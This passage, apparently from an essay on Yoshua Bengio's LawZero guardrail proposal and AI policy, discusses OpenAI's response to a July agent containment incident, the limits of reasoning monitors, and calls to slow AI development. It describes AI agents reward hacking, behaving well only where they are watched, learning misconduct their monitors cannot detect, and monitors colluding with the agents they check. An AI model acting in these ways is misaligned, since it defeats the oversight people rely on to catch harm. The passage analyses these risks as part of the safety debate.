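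A reliable guardrail might let a developer continue a training run it would otherwise stop, or release a model it would otherwise withhold. That would be worth a lot of money, which strengthens the business case for LawZero's first product. But the guardrail could also bring more dangerous agents into use, and its mistakes would then matter more.

The delays show that a leading developer can put off some of its most advanced training. They are much weaker evidence of what would be lost by doing without agents permanently, since OpenAI only postponed the runs.

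### What developers adopted instead

OpenAI locked away the research model and tightened its controls on internet access, test environments and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also put much more computing power into monitoring the reasoning that models write while they work, and set stricter alignment requirements throughout model development. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

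These measures make agents safer to train and use but don't replace them. OpenAI improved its monitor by teaching it to find the kinds of behavior seen in the July incident. This should help with similar cases, but the monitor may still miss new kinds. If developers also train models to satisfy the monitor, the models may learn misconduct that it can't detect, a danger the MONA researchers compared to a weak antibiotic.

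Wiblin believed that Anthropic uses its Mythos model to monitor other copies of Mythos because weaker models do the job less well. He saw a contradiction in trusting a model to monitor itself when the company didn't trust it to work unmonitored. He suggested that a monitor trained differently could be useful even if it were less capable, because it would be less likely to cooperate with the agent. Bengio agreed. A useful guardrail would therefore cost less than Bengio's 2025 statement implied, though a weaker monitor would still leave the agent more loopholes.

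According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun work on a joint standards body. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, an interview published in November, Bengio said LawZero had turned to shorter-term goals because he now expected things to go wrong sooner. LawZero wants to demonstrate a training method that does not lead almost systematically to reward hacking.

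He compared current training to rewarding drivers for arriving early while placing speed detectors along the road. The drivers learn where the detectors are and slow down only there. By this comparison, LawZero's guardrail is another detector. He contrasted these drivers with one who behaves well everywhere because he believes that God is always watching. That driver still wants to arrive, so the example describes a well-behaved agent and fits Bengio's later plan for an honest agent better than his original plan for a system with no goals.

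### Calls to slow down and build something else

The incidents also strengthened calls to slow AI development. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. The letter, whose text appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asked for preparation rather than an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

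In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, accusing his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger, who led the work on conditioning predictors, now runs a team at Anthropic that tests its alignment methods. BetaKit's *Are AI labs "gambling with our lives"?* (2026) reports that he put the chance of AI killing all humans in the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet for solving the problem. The article also reports that US legislators, including Senator Bernie Sanders, had introduced a bill to ban developing superintelligent AI.

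Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then called for slower development, with support from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) explains why agreement among executives might not be enough. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public, they feared that an agreement to slow down would break competition law, and Chinese companies had produced competitive models. President Trump rejected a slowdown because he feared falling behind China. By November, Anthropic had become the first of the leading AI laboratories to go public.

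Most of these proposals concern how fast companies develop AI, or who oversees them. Bengio also wants companies to build a different kind of system. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he argued for starting with non-agentic AI as a possible path to safe agents. His most urgent request in the 2026 interview was that companies stop designing the next generation of AI with systems they can't trust.

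In October, Bengio (2026) told researchers at frontier AI companies, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, that he had once believed what he needed to believe to continue his own work. A few days later, he joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator and for companies to make AI security breaches public, according to Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*.

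Bengio made his case for a slowdown most fully in the November interview. He argued that the risk grows with capability and that companies don't know how to stop their models from harming people. In his view, keeping a dangerous model inside a company isn't enough, since someone could leak it or copy the method. He thought intervention was most urgent in the training of future models, which takes more of companies' computing power than running existing ones. Companies could instead use that computing power to make existing models useful to society.

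A slowdown would give LawZero time to test Scientist AI, which would answer the objection that it may arrive too late. In December, Scott (2026) argues in *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* for slowing the release of unsafe models to gain time for regulation and for AI that is safe by design. But a limit on the computing power used for training would also apply to a full-sized Scientist AI, unless the rules made an exception. Regulators would then need a way to verify that developers using the exception were training predictors and not agents.

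Critics suspect that large companies support regulation to make it expensive for smaller ones to compete. Bengio replies that a voluntary slowdown would cost the large companies enormous sums. This reply is more convincing about a slowdown than about permanent rules, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones.

Bengio doesn't expect technology alone to be enough, because someone could remove the guardrail or use an honest system to gain power over other people. He proposed a treaty under which countries would develop advanced AI safely, promise not to use it to dominate one another, and share its benefits. Competition makes such a treaty difficult, but a capable and demonstrably safe design would make it easier for governments to demand safety without expecting to fall behind rivals. No one has built that design yet, so governments acting now would have to do so without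 it, and they would be restraining companies that sell agents customers already use.
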